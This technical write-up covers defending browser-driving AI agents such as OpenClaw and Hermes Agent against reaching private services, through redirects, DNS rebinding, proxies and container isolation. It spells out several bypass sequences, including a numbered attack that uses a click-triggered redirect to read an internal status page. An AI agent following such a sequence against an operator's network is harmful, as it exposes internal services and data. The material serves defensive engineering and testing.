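An allowlist suits an agent with a narrow job, such as checking orders on five suppliers' websites. The company's agent has to summarise whatever page a visitor submits, so it must block private addresses instead.

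Even for a narrow job, an allowlist of names has weaknesses. Web pages load images and scripts from other sites, so applying the list to every request breaks some pages, but applying it only to navigation lets background requests go anywhere. An approved site may have a page that redirects to any address supplied in the link, and a rule such as `*.example.com` may include subdomains that strangers control. An approved name can also resolve to a private address, so the checker should still classify the address unless the operator has deliberately approved a private service.

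Blocking names is a poor way to protect private services, because an attacker can point a different public name at the same private address or use the address itself. Nous Research suggests using Hermes's website blocklist to keep the agent away from internal services and admin panels, and gives `*.internal.company.com` as an example. The operator needs a rule based on addresses to protect those services, though the blocklist is useful for public sites that the agent shouldn't visit.

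OpenClaw supports both a blocklist and an allowlist. Its `blockedHostnames` setting takes priority over everything else, while `allowedHostnames` can make exceptions to the private-address block, including for `localhost`. Blocking `*.example.com` does not block `example.com` itself, so an operator who wants to block the whole domain must list both.

OpenClaw applies `blockedHostnames` before it looks up a hostname. This order is sensible because a lookup sends information out of the network, so a checker that looks up a name before refusing it may already have leaked data. In Trail of Bits' tests, agents leaked data by looking up names that contained it.

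### Where a single check falls short

Even if the company's software runs every test in the list above, it can still approve a public page that redirects to the status page, because it checks only the first address.

A later click can have the same effect, but the click command contains no address to check. A script can open a new window, which makes its first request before the control software has time to examine it. A background request doesn't change the tab's address, so a check of that address alone can't detect it. Service workers are harder still to follow because they sit between the page and the network and, as Playwright's *Service Workers* explains, can handle the page's requests like a proxy.

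OpenClaw's developers found these routes one at a time. In April 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-42430* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's strict checks could miss a private destination when Playwright followed a redirect. CIRCL's *GHSA-VR5G-MMX7-H897* (2026), published the same day, described a flaw involving navigation that started from an interaction with the page. Version 2026.4.8 fixed the second flaw, and both advisories refer to the same code change.

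Even after the fix, pressing a key or typing and submitting text could bypass the check that followed an action, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43580* (2026). OpenClaw corrected this in version 2026.4.10, but another flaw in page actions remained.

### CVE-2026-53812

GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) describes that flaw, which let some Playwright actions cause navigation after OpenClaw's check had finished. On the company's network, an attack would have worked like this:

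1. Someone with access to OpenClaw's browser controls opens a hostile public page. The page passes the check.
2. The caller tells the browser to click a button there.
3. The click sends the tab to the status page at 10.0.0.20. OpenClaw has finished checking and doesn't notice.
4. The caller runs a script in the tab, using OpenClaw's evaluation command, and reads the status page.

OpenClaw is designed to let trusted operators run scripts on any page its rules allow, so the fault was that the browser had reached a page they did not allow.

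OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.18. It numbers its releases by date, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) dates the public record to 11 June, so users who updated promptly had the fix more than three weeks earlier. Corgea reproduces two recommendations for those who could not update. The first is to give browser control only to trusted operators. The second is to avoid using it on untrusted pages when sensitive private services are nearby, which would rule out much of what people use browsing agents for.

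GitLab rates the flaw 7.7 (high), while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.5.18* rates it 4.9 (medium) using a different version of the scoring system. Both assume that an attacker can read private information but can't change anything, which is a little optimistic because some services act on a request as soon as a browser opens the address.

### When the name changes after the check

DNS rebinding can also defeat the check, because the control software and the browser usually look up the name separately. The times in this example are only illustrative:

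| Time | What happens | Address behind the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The control software looks up the attacker's name | A public address |
| 0.02 s | The check approves the name | A public address |
| 0.05 s | The control software gives Chromium the web address, which still contains the name | A public address |
| 0.10 s | The attacker's name server changes its answer | 10.0.0.20 |
| 0.15 s | Chromium looks up the name | 10.0.0.20 |
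| 0.16 s | Chromium connects to the status page and requests it | 10.0.0.20 |
| 1.00 s | The control software reads the page's text | 10.0.0.20 |

The gap lasts from the first lookup to Chromium's own lookup. Checking again just before navigation would shorten the gap but not close it, because Chromium would still do its lookup afterwards.

A URL fetcher can close the gap by connecting to the IP address it has just checked, a technique called DNS pinning. OpenClaw's web tools did this, but according to OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026), they could lose the pinning if the machine's settings specified a proxy. The tools still checked the destination, but the connection could then follow a different route.

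Pinning is harder with a browser because Chromium opens its own connections. GCVE's *GHSA-XQ94-R468-QWGJ* (2026) describes a rebinding flaw in OpenClaw's browser controls in which the address OpenClaw checked could differ from the one Chromium used. OpenClaw 2026.4.10 fixed this by refusing hostnames not on the allowlist when the operator has chosen a restrictive policy.

This works because an attacker generally can't change the DNS records of a site the operator has approved. But the agent can no longer open other websites by name. The company's page summariser could not work under this rule, so it would need something that checks the address when the connection opens, such as a controlled proxy.

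The control software can at least detect rebinding afterwards. Playwright's `serverAddr` method returns the IP address of the server that sent a response. This is better evidence than a second DNS lookup, since the attacker's name server may be returning a public address again. But by then the browser has already received the status page's response. If the browser uses a proxy, the method may return the proxy's address instead.

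### Checking where the browser ended up

Hermes Agent's `browser_navigate` command, which opens a page in the browser, once checked addresses only against the website blocklist, even though its web and image tools refused private addresses. An agent could therefore use the command to open localhost, a private address or the cloud metadata service. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.5.0 (v2026.3.28)* (2026) lists the fix, pull request 3058, among its security changes.

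The fix added the missing check before navigation and a second check of the tab's final address after the page loaded. If a redirect had led to a private address, Hermes replaced the page with `about:blank`, an empty page, and returned an error to the model. A later snapshot of the tab would show the empty page instead of the private one.

Nous Research also changed the browser command to refuse every address when Hermes could not load the code that classifies addresses. The command had been written to approve every address in that case, so a broken installation could have disabled the protection without anyone noticing.

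The final-address check detects a private request but doesn't prevent it. If a public page redirects to the company's status page, events happen in this order:

1. The browser sends a request to 10.0.0.20.
2. The status page receives the request and replies.
3. The browser displays the reply.
4. Hermes sees the private address and replaces the page.

Replacing the page after detection keeps its contents from the model, so the visitor can't get them in a summary. But it doesn't undo any change the request made. If a form sent the "Restart billing" request, billing would already have restarted.

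The check also protects information only if a failed result blocks every command that can return the page's contents. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62227* (2026) describes OpenClaw snapshot commands that did not check where the browser had ended up after navigation. Version 2026.5.26 fixed the flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-hcm3-8f6r-6xwg* (2026) describes debugging and export commands that could reuse an already open private tab even though OpenClaw's rules blocked it. Replacing the page, as Hermes did, is safer than leaving it open and relying on each command to check.

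Nous Research's *Browser Automation* now lists `browser_exec` as the main browser tool and no longer mentions `browser_navigate`. With `browser_exec`, the model writes a short Python program that Hermes runs to control the browser. One program can open a page, click several buttons and read the result, so Hermes no longer has a separate navigation command to check each time.

Hermes instead looks for web addresses written in the program, so it can miss one that the program puts together while running. Nous Research also acknowledges that this check does not cover what the browser does afterwards, so it won't stop a public page that redirects to a metadata address, the kind of redirect that the March fix caught. The same documentation includes a more general statement that Hermes checks each step of a redirect, but the specific warning about the browser is safer to rely on.

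Hermes does not block private addresses when the browser and the agent's command line both run on the user's own machine. It lets the browser open local services because the command line can already reach them. It still blocks hard-coded metadata addresses. For cloud machines, Nous Research recommends a firewall rule or version 2 of AWS's metadata service with a limit of one network hop. If the browser runs on the cloud machine itself, version 2's token requirement helps more than the hop limit.

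### OpenClaw's present design

OpenClaw still checks the address before a direct navigation command. It now also watches for navigation while the agent uses a page:

1. The agent clicks, scrolls, types, fills in a form, runs a script or takes another guarded action.
2. During the action, and for a limited period afterwards, OpenClaw intercepts attempts to load a new document in the tab or in a frame.
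3. If the rules forbid the destination, OpenClaw stops the load before the browser sends an HTTP request.
4. OpenClaw then tries to check the tab's final address.

The extra period is necessary because a page's script could otherwise wait until the click had finished and then open the private page.

Interception is better than checking the final address. If it works, the status page never receives the request, so it can't restart billing or send back any data. Chromium may still have opened a connection in advance. A connection without a request usually does little harm, though a log at 10.0.0.20 might record it.

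The gaps OpenClaw acknowledges in its page-level checks, such as redirects and service workers, remain. A script that runs after the extra period ends can also bypass the interception.

Several of these gaps come from Playwright. Its page-level routing, which lets a developer's code intercept requests, calls that code only for the first address in a chain of redirects. It also misses the first request from a popup and any requests that a service worker handles. A developer can catch popup requests by attaching the routing to the whole browser context, and can block service workers when creating the context. Blocking service workers may disable features such as offline use on some websites.

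Intercepting every request throughout the session would catch late scripts and many background requests, but the control software would have to examine every image and script. It still would not prevent DNS rebinding, because the request is intercepted before Chromium decides which IP address to use for the hostname.

The table shows how each kind of check handles a private destination. In every row except the first, the agent starts from a public address that has passed the first check.

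| How the browser reaches the private service | Check before navigation | OpenClaw's interception during actions | Check of the final address |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command | Prevents the request | Not needed | Not needed |
| A redirect | Misses it | Can miss it | Detects it after the service replies |
| A click that changes the page at once | Misses it | Prevents the request | Detects it if interception fails |
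| A script that changes the page after the extra period | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if OpenClaw checks again |
| A new window | Misses it | Can miss the first request | Detects it if OpenClaw checks the new window |
| A frame that loads during an action | Misses it | Prevents the request | Misses it, because the tab's address stays public |
| A background request or service worker | Misses it | Can miss it | Misses it |
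| DNS rebinding | Misses it, unless only approved names are allowed | Can miss it | Can miss it, because the address still contains the attacker's name |

Frames need particular care because the agent can read their contents. OpenClaw describes interception only for actions, while for direct navigation it describes a check in advance. A frame from a private address that loads with the first page might therefore not be blocked.

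OpenClaw describes the final-address check as a way to detect and quarantine a private page. For complete prevention, it tells operators to isolate the browser's network or use a proxy that enforces the rules. An operator who relies on detection in the meantime should assume that each alert means a request has already reached the private service. Besides closing the tab, someone needs to check the service's log and find out whether the request changed anything.

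## Sending browser traffic through a proxy that enforces the rules

A forward proxy can close most of the gaps in a destination check because it opens the connections itself. The browser sends its requests to the proxy, which looks up each destination, tests the address, and either connects to that same address or refuses.

ConnectOnion, which develops agent software, arrived at this design while building a browser that people can control remotely. ConnectOnion's *The URL Passed, but the Socket Was Still Unknown* (2026) describes the first plan, which was to look up a name, reject private addresses and then tell Playwright to open the page. The developers dropped this plan when they noticed that Chromium would look up the name again. They decided that the rule belongs in "the component that chooses and opens the socket" (a socket is a program's end of a network connection).

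### One HTTPS visit through the proxy

Suppose the company with the page-summarising agent routes the agent's browser through a proxy, and a visitor asks for a summary of `https://news.example/`.

1. The browser asks the proxy for a tunnel with the request `CONNECT news.example:443`. It has not looked up the name. According to Chromium's *Proxy support in Chrome*, Chrome always leaves that to an HTTP proxy.
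2. The proxy looks up the name and receives one or more IP addresses.
3. It tests all of them against the private and special-use ranges.
4. If any address is in one of those ranges, the proxy returns an error and opens no connection.
5. Otherwise it connects to one of the addresses it has just tested, using the number instead of the name.
6. It tells the browser that the tunnel is ready and from then on copies data in both directions.
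7. The browser sets up encryption with the website through the tunnel, checks the site's certificate and requests the page.

The proxy needs no decryption to do this, because the browser has to give the host and port before encryption starts.

The company's status page uses plain HTTP, so the browser would send the proxy the whole request, including the address `http://10.0.0.20:8080/`, instead of requesting a tunnel. The proxy would have to apply the same test to this request, because a proxy that tested only tunnels would let the visitor read the status page.

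DNS rebinding fails because the proxy looks up the name once for each connection and connects to the address it tested. The attacker's name server can change its answer after step 2 without affecting that connection. If the browser later needs another connection to the same name, the proxy looks up the name again and tests the resulting address.

Redirects to other sites also go back to step 1, since each new site needs a new connection. Requests for frames and images, WebSocket connections, the first request from a popup and requests from service workers go through step 1 too. OpenClaw's page-level checks can miss several of these. The proxy can apply the rules without identifying which page or script caused a request.

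### What the proxy cannot see

For an HTTPS site, the proxy can see the host, the port, and the amount and timing of the traffic, but not the path, headers or content. Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* documents this limit in a proxy that controls which hosts an agent's tools can contact. The proxy can allow or deny a host but can't inspect what a tool sends there.

The proxy can't inspect what the browser sends through a tunnel. This matters little for protecting private services, because a tunnel to a public address stays connected to that address whatever the browser sends. It matters more for data theft, because the proxy can't distinguish an agent that reads a public forum from one that posts the company's secrets there.

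Some proxies do decrypt traffic. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes one that keeps real API keys out of Hermes Agent's command-line sandbox. The sandbox has only substitute tokens, which the proxy replaces with the real keys in outgoing requests. The proxy has to decrypt the requests to replace the tokens, so the sandbox must trust certificates that the proxy issues. Anyone who stole the proxy's signing key could therefore impersonate websites to the sandbox. An operator who only wants to block private addresses has no reason to take that risk.

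### Chromium's exception for loopback

With the proxy set, Chromium sends a request for the status page at 10.0.0.20 to the proxy, but it connects directly to `localhost`, names ending in `.localhost`, loopback addresses and link-local addresses such as 169.254.169.254. An operator who sets a proxy and changes nothing else therefore leaves the browser a direct route to services on its own machine and to the cloud metadata service.

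Chromium made this exception because browsers give pages from localhost some of the privileges of an encrypted site. Without it, someone who controlled the proxy settings could answer in localhost's place and gain those privileges. Chrome 71 introduced the exception for proxy auto-config (PAC) scripts, small programs that choose a proxy for each address, and Chrome 72 extended it to manual settings. The exception makes sense for a laptop on a network that supplies its own proxy settings. With a remotely driven browser, however, the operator controls the proxy and needs to guard against the requester, whose requests to localhost can bypass the proxy because of the exception.

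An operator can remove Chrome's proxy exception for localhost by starting the browser with `--proxy-bypass-list="<-loopback>"`. The proxy then receives requests for localhost and can refuse them. This works only with manual proxy settings, because Chromium has no way to remove the exception when a PAC script chooses the proxy.

Playwright has its own proxy settings. The documentation for playwright_rs, a Rust interface to Playwright, describes settings for a whole browser or a single context, each with an optional bypass list. An operator who uses these settings or Playwright's `exposeNetwork` option should test where requests for localhost go.

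Settings copied from an office computer may add more exceptions. The rule `<local>` makes Chrome connect directly to any hostname without a dot, such as `status` in `http://status/`. A rule for a range such as 10.0.0.0/8 applies only when the URL itself contains an IP address in that range. With that rule, Chrome would open `http://10.0.0.20:8080/` directly but send a request for a name that resolves to 10.0.0.20 through the proxy. An operator who tested only the name would miss the direct connection.

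Chrome can also fall back to a direct connection when it can't reach the proxy, if the operator has listed `direct://` as an alternative. It then prefers the direct route for five minutes. Without that alternative, pages fail to load. A refusal from the proxy doesn't cause a fallback, because Chrome stopped counting a refused tunnel as a proxy failure in version 67. PAC scripts are riskier here too, because Chrome often connects directly if it can't download the script, unless the operator has marked the script as mandatory.

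### WebRTC and other UDP traffic

An HTTP proxy carries web requests and WebSockets, which normally use TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection before sending data. WebRTC, the browser feature for video calls, prefers UDP, which sends packets without setting up a connection. *WebRTC IP Address Handling Requirements* (Uberti and Shieh, 2021) specifies that WebRTC should not use a proxy by default, because proxied calls are slower and sound worse. If the browser has a direct route to the internet, WebRTC's first packets bypass the proxy.

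The same standard defines a "force proxy" mode, in which WebRTC must use the page's proxy and doesn't use UDP if the proxy can't carry it. According to webrtcHacks, a site for WebRTC developers, Chrome doesn't use this mode by default, but the setting `disable_non_proxied_udp` turns it on. Microsoft documents the same value as a policy for Edge. Replacing the HTTP proxy with a SOCKS5 proxy doesn't help, because Chrome uses SOCKS5 only for TCP, even though the protocol can carry UDP.

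A hostile page couldn't use WebRTC to read the company's status page, because an ordinary web server doesn't respond to WebRTC packets. The hostile page could still send a short message to a program listening for one, as Meta's script did in Local Mess.

In an earlier Chromium mailing list thread, *using proxy for non-http traffic* (2015), Shieh considered having Chrome turn off UDP whenever it detected a proxy. Another developer, Eric Roman, replied that Chrome had no single proxy setting to detect. DNS lookups ignored the proxy, extensions could open their own connections, and certificate checks and preloading might use different proxy settings or none. Chrome has changed a lot since 2015, so an operator should test whether these exceptions still apply.

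| Traffic | Route when the operator only sets an HTTP proxy | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, frames, images, `fetch` and WebSockets, including those to 10.0.0.20 | Through the proxy | An entry in the bypass list |
| `localhost`, loopback addresses and the metadata address | Direct | `<-loopback>` in the bypass list |
| Any website while the proxy is down | None, so the page fails | A direct fallback |
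| WebRTC | Direct, if the network allows it | `disable_non_proxied_udp` |

### Why direct connections must fail as well

ConnectOnion's *A Private Tab Is Not a Private Browser* (2026) gives a longer list of launch settings. ConnectOnion removes the loopback exception, turns off WebRTC's direct UDP and blocks service workers. It also turns off QUIC, a UDP-based protocol that many websites use in place of TCP, and makes name lookups inside the browser fail. ConnectOnion still doesn't consider these settings proof that no traffic bypasses the proxy, because an extension, a company policy or a future version of Chromium could restore a direct route.

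The operator therefore has to block direct connections with an operating system or network rule that lets the browser reach only the proxy. With this rule in place, if the operator forgets a launch setting, the page fails to load instead of opening a private service.

Uberti and Shieh also suggest using a firewall to force WebRTC through a proxy, but only for traffic leaving the organisation, so direct connections inside it are still permitted. For an agent's browser, blocking those internal connections matters most. Loopback traffic needs separate treatment because it never reaches a firewall elsewhere on the network.

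### OpenClaw's network proxy

OpenClaw's *Network proxy* describes an optional setup in which OpenClaw sends its own traffic through a proxy that the operator must supply and run. The proxy should look up destinations itself and refuse private and special-use addresses when it connects, for both plain HTTP and tunnels. It should accept connections only from OpenClaw. It should log each destination, the decision and the reason, but never cookies, login headers or the content of requests.

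OpenClaw also advises against hostname allowlists unless the operator fully trusts the DNS servers involved. A proxy that also checks the IP address doesn't depend on that trust.

A setting called `loopbackMode` controls what OpenClaw does with its own requests to loopback:

| Mode | Requests from OpenClaw to loopback |
|---|---|
| `gateway-only`, the default | Connect directly |
| `proxy` | Go through the proxy |
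| `block` | OpenClaw refuses connections to its gateway, to the browser's debugging port and to guarded local model services |

Despite its name, the default exempts all of OpenClaw's loopback HTTP and WebSocket requests, not only those to the gateway. OpenClaw still applies its own destination checks to untrusted addresses, so its fetching tools should refuse localhost even in this mode.

The direct route exists because OpenClaw's parts connect to each other over loopback. Version 2026.9.4 added a local relay for OpenAI's Codex, and the proxy routing in use at the time could send the relay's traffic to the external proxy, where it failed. The `proxy` mode can cause the same fault if the proxy runs on another machine, because `127.0.0.1` then refers to that machine. Other agents have had this problem too. *Browser agent fails with 502 Bad Gateway*, a user report on Google's AI developer forum,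 traces the failure to Playwright's request for the browser's debugging port, which had gone to the system proxy.

OpenClaw's proxy routing covers the usual ways JavaScript programs make web requests and open WebSockets. It replaces the connection settings of many third-party libraries so that they can't accidentally bypass the proxy. It doesn't cover programs that open their own network connections, such as OpenClaw's IRC chat client. Other programs that OpenClaw starts may also connect directly unless they read and apply the proxy settings. OpenClaw states that the proxy routing is "not an OS-level network sandbox".

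### The browser OpenClaw launches

The browser is one of the programs the network proxy doesn't cover. OpenClaw's *Browser configuration* explains that the managed Chrome connects directly by default, even when the usual proxy environment variables are set. An operator who sets up only the network proxy has protected OpenClaw's own requests, but a visitor's redirect to the status page would still go straight from Chrome to 10.0.0.20.

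The operator can pass Chrome a proxy setting through OpenClaw's `browser.extraArgs`. But OpenClaw's strict mode, which blocks private addresses, prevents a browser from starting with an explicit proxy. The operator must first permit private-network access. This turns off the block that would have stopped a direct command to open the status page, so the operator has to rely on the proxy's checks instead of OpenClaw's.

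Permitting private access in OpenClaw and relying on a proxy to block it works well if the proxy refuses private addresses and the browser has no other route. Otherwise, the browser can end up less protected than before. OpenClaw suggests a PAC script as one way to set the proxy, but a PAC script can't override Chromium's rule that loopback requests bypass the proxy. A requester could then open localhost directly, and neither OpenClaw nor the proxy would stop it. An operator can prevent this by using `--proxy-server` with `<-loopback>` instead.

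An operator may be able to keep both protections by starting Chrome separately, with the proxy already set, and having OpenClaw attach to it. OpenClaw's strict mode also checks the address of a remote debugging port, so the operator may need to approve that one host.

### How a proxy weakened OpenClaw's address check

OpenClaw launches Chrome without a proxy because proxy settings could weaken the browser's address checks. Such settings had already weakened the checks on OpenClaw's web tools, a flaw recorded as GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375. According to OSV, the flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.1 on machines where environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` specified a proxy.

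Without a proxy, `web_fetch` connected to the address it had tested. With one, an attack could have gone like this:

1. The requester supplies a web address containing a name that the attacker owns.
2. OpenClaw looks up the name, receives a public address and approves it.
3. OpenClaw then hands the request to its proxy client, which doesn't use the approved address.
4. The proxy receives the name and looks it up again. This time the attacker's name server answers 10.0.0.20.
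5. The proxy connects to the status page and returns its contents.

OpenClaw had checked an address, but the proxy chose the address the connection actually used. The attack worked only if the proxy allowed connections to private addresses, and the possible harm depended on what the proxy could reach. Many company proxies exist to save bandwidth or keep logs, and they may have access to more of the internal network than the agent's machine does.

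Version 2026.3.2 keeps the approved address for untrusted destinations. An operator who trusts the proxy to do the checking can switch on `useTrustedEnvProxy`, which lets the proxy look up names for `web_fetch`. Operators who couldn't update could turn off the web tools or clear the proxy variables, which restored the direct connection to the approved address.

### Testing whether the proxy refuses

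OpenClaw can't inspect the proxy's rules, so its `openclaw proxy validate` command tests them by sending requests through the proxy. By default it sends two. The first goes to `https://example.com/` and must succeed. The second goes to a temporary server that OpenClaw starts on loopback, which the proxy must fail to reach. The temporary server includes a new random token in its reply for each run.

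| Result of the request to the temporary server | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A reply containing the token | Fail, because the proxy reached the server |
| A successful reply without the token | Fail, because something else answered |
| An error reply without the token | Pass |
| No reply, only a connection error | Pass |

The last row is reasonable because the temporary server is known to be running, so if a request to it fails, something along the way has probably refused it. The request to example.com rules out the simplest other explanation, that the whole proxy is down.

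A connection error is weaker evidence that the proxy blocked the request when the operator supplies the address. If the operator tests the status page while its server is restarting, the request fails even though the proxy might have allowed it, and the page may be reachable an hour later. A missing route or the wrong port number would cause the same error. OpenClaw therefore counts a connection error as a failed test for any address the operator adds to the forbidden list. It also counts any HTTP reply as a failure, because it can't determine whether the proxy or the service sent it. Taken literally, these two rules mean that such an address can almost never pass.

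Even the temporary server can give a false pass if the proxy runs on a different machine. The proxy would try its own loopback address, where the server isn't running, and return an error whether or not it has a rule against loopback. The default test also covers only loopback, so a proxy that refused 127.0.0.1 but allowed 10.0.0.20 would pass.

The test also uses OpenClaw's own client instead of the browser, so it can't detect a direct route that Chromium takes. ConnectOnion's approach can, because it starts servers at private addresses, has the browser try to reach them by every available means and passes only if no server records a connection. The server's connection count is better evidence than a browser error, because a browser may report an error after its request has arrived. The operator should first confirm that each server answers someone who is allowed to reach it.

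### A browser kept offline

ModPageSpeed, a program that optimises websites, takes a stricter approach when it turns pages into plain text for AI crawlers. ModPageSpeed's *Air-Gapped Headless Rendering* describes a Chrome browser that makes no network requests at all. A separate process fetches what each page needs:

1. Before loading a page, the renderer uses CDP to put Chrome offline and pause every request. If either command fails, the renderer stops.
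2. The page asks for a file, such as a stylesheet, and Chrome pauses the request.
3. If the renderer already has a copy, it gives that to Chrome.
4. If not, it checks whether its rules allow a request of this type to this host.
5. The separate process looks up the host, tests all its addresses and runs curl, a common download program, with one tested address fixed in the command.
6. If the reply is a redirect, the new address goes back to step 4.
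7. The renderer gives the result to Chrome as though it had come from a stored copy.

The proxy allows two groups of hosts. Hosts on the operator's list must resolve only to public addresses. The site that ModPageSpeed is rendering may have a private address, since customers' web servers often do, but never a link-local one. Blocking link-local addresses keeps the renderer from reaching the metadata service even if the site's DNS records point there.

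ModPageSpeed also guards against the mistake in GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375. It removes all proxy variables before running curl and tells curl not to use a proxy, so the connection has to go to the tested address.

With an ordinary proxy, the browser can still try to connect directly if the operator forgets a setting. In ModPageSpeed's design, Chrome is offline, so if a rule is missing, the page usually just fails to load a file. But offline mode is also a browser setting, and ModPageSpeed's description doesn't mention WebRTC, so a network rule that blocks Chrome's direct connections would be useful here too.

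This protection greatly limits what pages can do. The fetcher never downloads images or video, and it refuses WebSockets and the small background messages that sites use for analytics. It strips cookies from replies, which rules out most logins. At most 32 fetches can run at once for a page, and any beyond that fail. The renderer handles one page at a time. These limits matter little when the only output is text, and the company's page summariser could probably work within them. They would stop an agent that has to sign in to a supplier's website and place an order.

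### Smokescreen

Smokescreen is an established proxy that applies the same rule as the example proxy. Stripe, the payments company, built it because Stripe sends payment notifications to web addresses that customers supply, and a customer could supply an internal one. Stripe's *Smokescreen* explains that the proxy looks up each requested name and checks that the address is public before connecting. The hosting company Fly.io recommends Smokescreen in *You should know about Server-Side Request Forgery*, partly because it refuses connections to the IPv6 range that contains Fly.io's private network.

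Smokescreen can also give each client its own list of permitted hosts. A client's policy can allow all hosts, allow all hosts while warning about unlisted ones, or refuse unlisted hosts. An operator can use the warning policy to find out which hosts a website needs before enforcing the list. Smokescreen normally identifies clients by certificates, which Chrome can present only to a proxy it reaches over an encrypted connection. An operator with a plain HTTP proxy would have to write code to identify the browser another way.

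Stripe warns that, as with other blocklists of names, a client can get around a ban on a hostname by using its IP address. GitLab's *CVE-2022-29188* (2022) records that a client could also avoid Smokescreen's deny list by putting square brackets around a hostname in a plain HTTP request. The flaw affected banned names, not the test for private addresses, but it shows that a proxy can have its own parsing mistakes and needs updates like any other software.

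All traffic through Smokescreen leaves from the same few public addresses, which Stripe gives to its financial partners so that they can recognise its traffic. If the company's agent shared such a proxy, a requester could use the agent's browser to open a partner's website from an address that the partner trusts. The site is public, so a test for private addresses would allow the request. An agent's proxy should therefore use a public address that no partner has approved. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (2026), a conference talk abstract, describes controlled egress as a protection for Stripe's own agent platform but doesn't name Smokescreen.

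Some proxies sold or shared for agents do not block private destinations. Apache Magpie's proxy always permits loopback because it is meant to stop agents from sending data to outside hosts. Crabbox, which runs browsers on leased machines, can route their traffic through a proxy on the operator's own machine. This could give those browsers access to the operator's home or office network. To prevent this, Crabbox by default refuses names that resolve to non-public addresses and connects only to the address it has tested.

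### Costs in compatibility and upkeep

A filtering proxy breaks fewer websites than ModPageSpeed's design because the browser still loads pages normally. Video calls work poorly or fail when WebRTC has to use TCP. Pages with many files may load more slowly because Chrome opens at most 32 connections at a time, across all websites, through an ordinary HTTP/1.1 proxy. The limit is higher for an encrypted proxy that supports HTTP/2.

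Requiring a password for the proxy can cause problems because Chromium ignores any username and password written into its manual proxy settings. When ConnectOnion tried an installed copy of Chrome, the browser reached the proxy but never sent the password, so no page would load. The failure was safe, since ConnectOnion's test server at a private address recorded no connections. ConnectOnion decided not to support ordinary Chrome for this purpose and to build the password step into its own version of the browser. An operator with a single browser could avoid needing a password by letting only that browser's machine or container connect to the proxy.

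Chromium assigns a proxy to a browser context rather than to a single tab. ConnectOnion therefore runs a separate browser for remote users, with its own profile and proxy, so the rules for strangers don't affect the owner's browsing.

Browsing also stops whenever the proxy does, so an operator under pressure may be tempted to add a fallback that connects directly. Someone has to keep the proxy's address ranges current and repeat the connection tests after each browser update. ModPageSpeed's design needs more of this maintenance because its code has to handle every type of request Chrome can make. It refuses types it doesn't recognise, so a new browser feature is more likely to break a page than to expose a private service.

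Tests of the proxy should include what it sends back to the browser. In ConnectOnion's *The gateway held, but the answer leaked*, an independent tester tried but failed to send even one byte to a destination that the proxy had not approved. The weakness was in the proxy's replies to the browser, which the tests of outgoing connections had not examined. ConnectOnion's *A browser on a server, using your address*, published on 30 August 2026, adds a check that the browser must pass before opening its first page, to prove that it used the proxy. Remote navigation was still switched off in that release.

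## Placing the browser on its own network and allowing exceptions

A proxy protects private services only if the browser has no other way to reach them. An operator can arrange this by running the browser in a container or a virtual machine and letting it connect only to the proxy. A container runs a program with its own files and network settings but shares the host machine's operating system kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. The operator can also rent a browser that runs elsewhere.

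| Where the browser runs | What `localhost` means | Internal network | Metadata service | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's machine | That machine | Reachable | Reachable on a cloud machine | Every service on the machine, and every one it can connect to |
| A container with default networking | The container | Usually reachable through the host | Often reachable on a cloud machine, depending on its token and hop settings | The browser's debugging port, neighbouring containers and some host services |
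| A container or virtual machine whose only exit is the filtering proxy | The container or virtual machine | Only what the proxy allows | Refused by the proxy | The debugging port, anything else running inside, and the proxy itself |
| A browser hosted elsewhere | The provider's machine | Unreachable, unless someone adds a private connection | Possibly the provider's, but not the operator's | The provider's own services, and any logins used in the browser |

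### How a container changes localhost

On Linux, each container normally has its own network namespace. Binghamton University's *Container Networking* describes a network namespace as a separate set of network interfaces, routes and firewall rules. Loopback is one of the interfaces, so each container has its own `localhost`.

Suppose the company moves its page summariser's browser into a Docker container on the same server, 10.0.0.5. Docker connects the container to its default network, a software switch called a bridge, and gives the container the address 172.17.0.2. If a visitor asks for `http://localhost:8080/`, the browser tries port 8080 inside the container. Nothing is listening there, so the connection fails, even if the server has an admin page on port 8080.

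The visitor then asks for the status page at `http://10.0.0.20:8080/`:

1. The container has no direct route to 10.0.0.20, so it sends the packet to its default gateway, which is the server's end of the bridge.
2. The server forwards the packet to the company's network and replaces the source address 172.17.0.2 with its own, 10.0.0.5. Network engineers call this masquerading.
3. The status page receives a request from 10.0.0.5 and replies.
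4. The server passes the reply back to the container.

The visitor gets the summary, and the status page's log looks the same as before the move. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, outside devices see only the host's address. The browser can probably find internal services by name too, because Docker's *Networking overview* says that containers use the host's DNS servers by default.

### Other ways out of a container

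A browser on the default bridge can connect to every port of every other container there, including ports that the operator never opened to the outside. If the company runs a database in a container on the same server and doesn't choose a network for it, the database joins that bridge. Docker calls this a risk and recommends creating a separate network for each group of containers that need to communicate.

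On a laptop, a container may also be able to reach the host's own services. Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, provides the name `host.docker.internal` for this, which How-To Geek describes as a working alias for the host's `localhost`. A requester who can't open the laptop's development server at `localhost:3000` could therefore try `host.docker.internal:3000`.

Containers can also use the laptop's VPN, because Docker sends their traffic out as if it came from the Docker application on the host. This is deliberate, since VPN software could otherwise cut containers off from internal registries, the servers where companies store their container images. But it means an agent's browser in a container on an employee's laptop may be able to open the status page whenever the employee connects to the office VPN.

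Docker also has a host networking mode, which removes the network separation. An operator who switches to it to fix a connection problem gives the browser access to the server's `localhost` again.

### Making the proxy the only exit

Docker's `--internal` option creates a network with no default route. Docker also adds firewall rules that drop traffic between it and other networks. An operator can use one as follows:

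1. Create an internal network and an ordinary one.
2. Connect the browser's container only to the internal network.
3. Connect the proxy's container to both.
4. Set the browser to use the proxy's address on the internal network.

The browser now has no direct route to 10.0.0.20. Its only other path is through the proxy, which blocks the request. But containers on an internal network can still reach the host through the network's gateway address, so a host service that listens there may remain reachable. The operator should also test whether the container can look up outside names, because Docker's built-in DNS server normally forwards such lookups to the host's DNS servers, and an agent could leak data through them.

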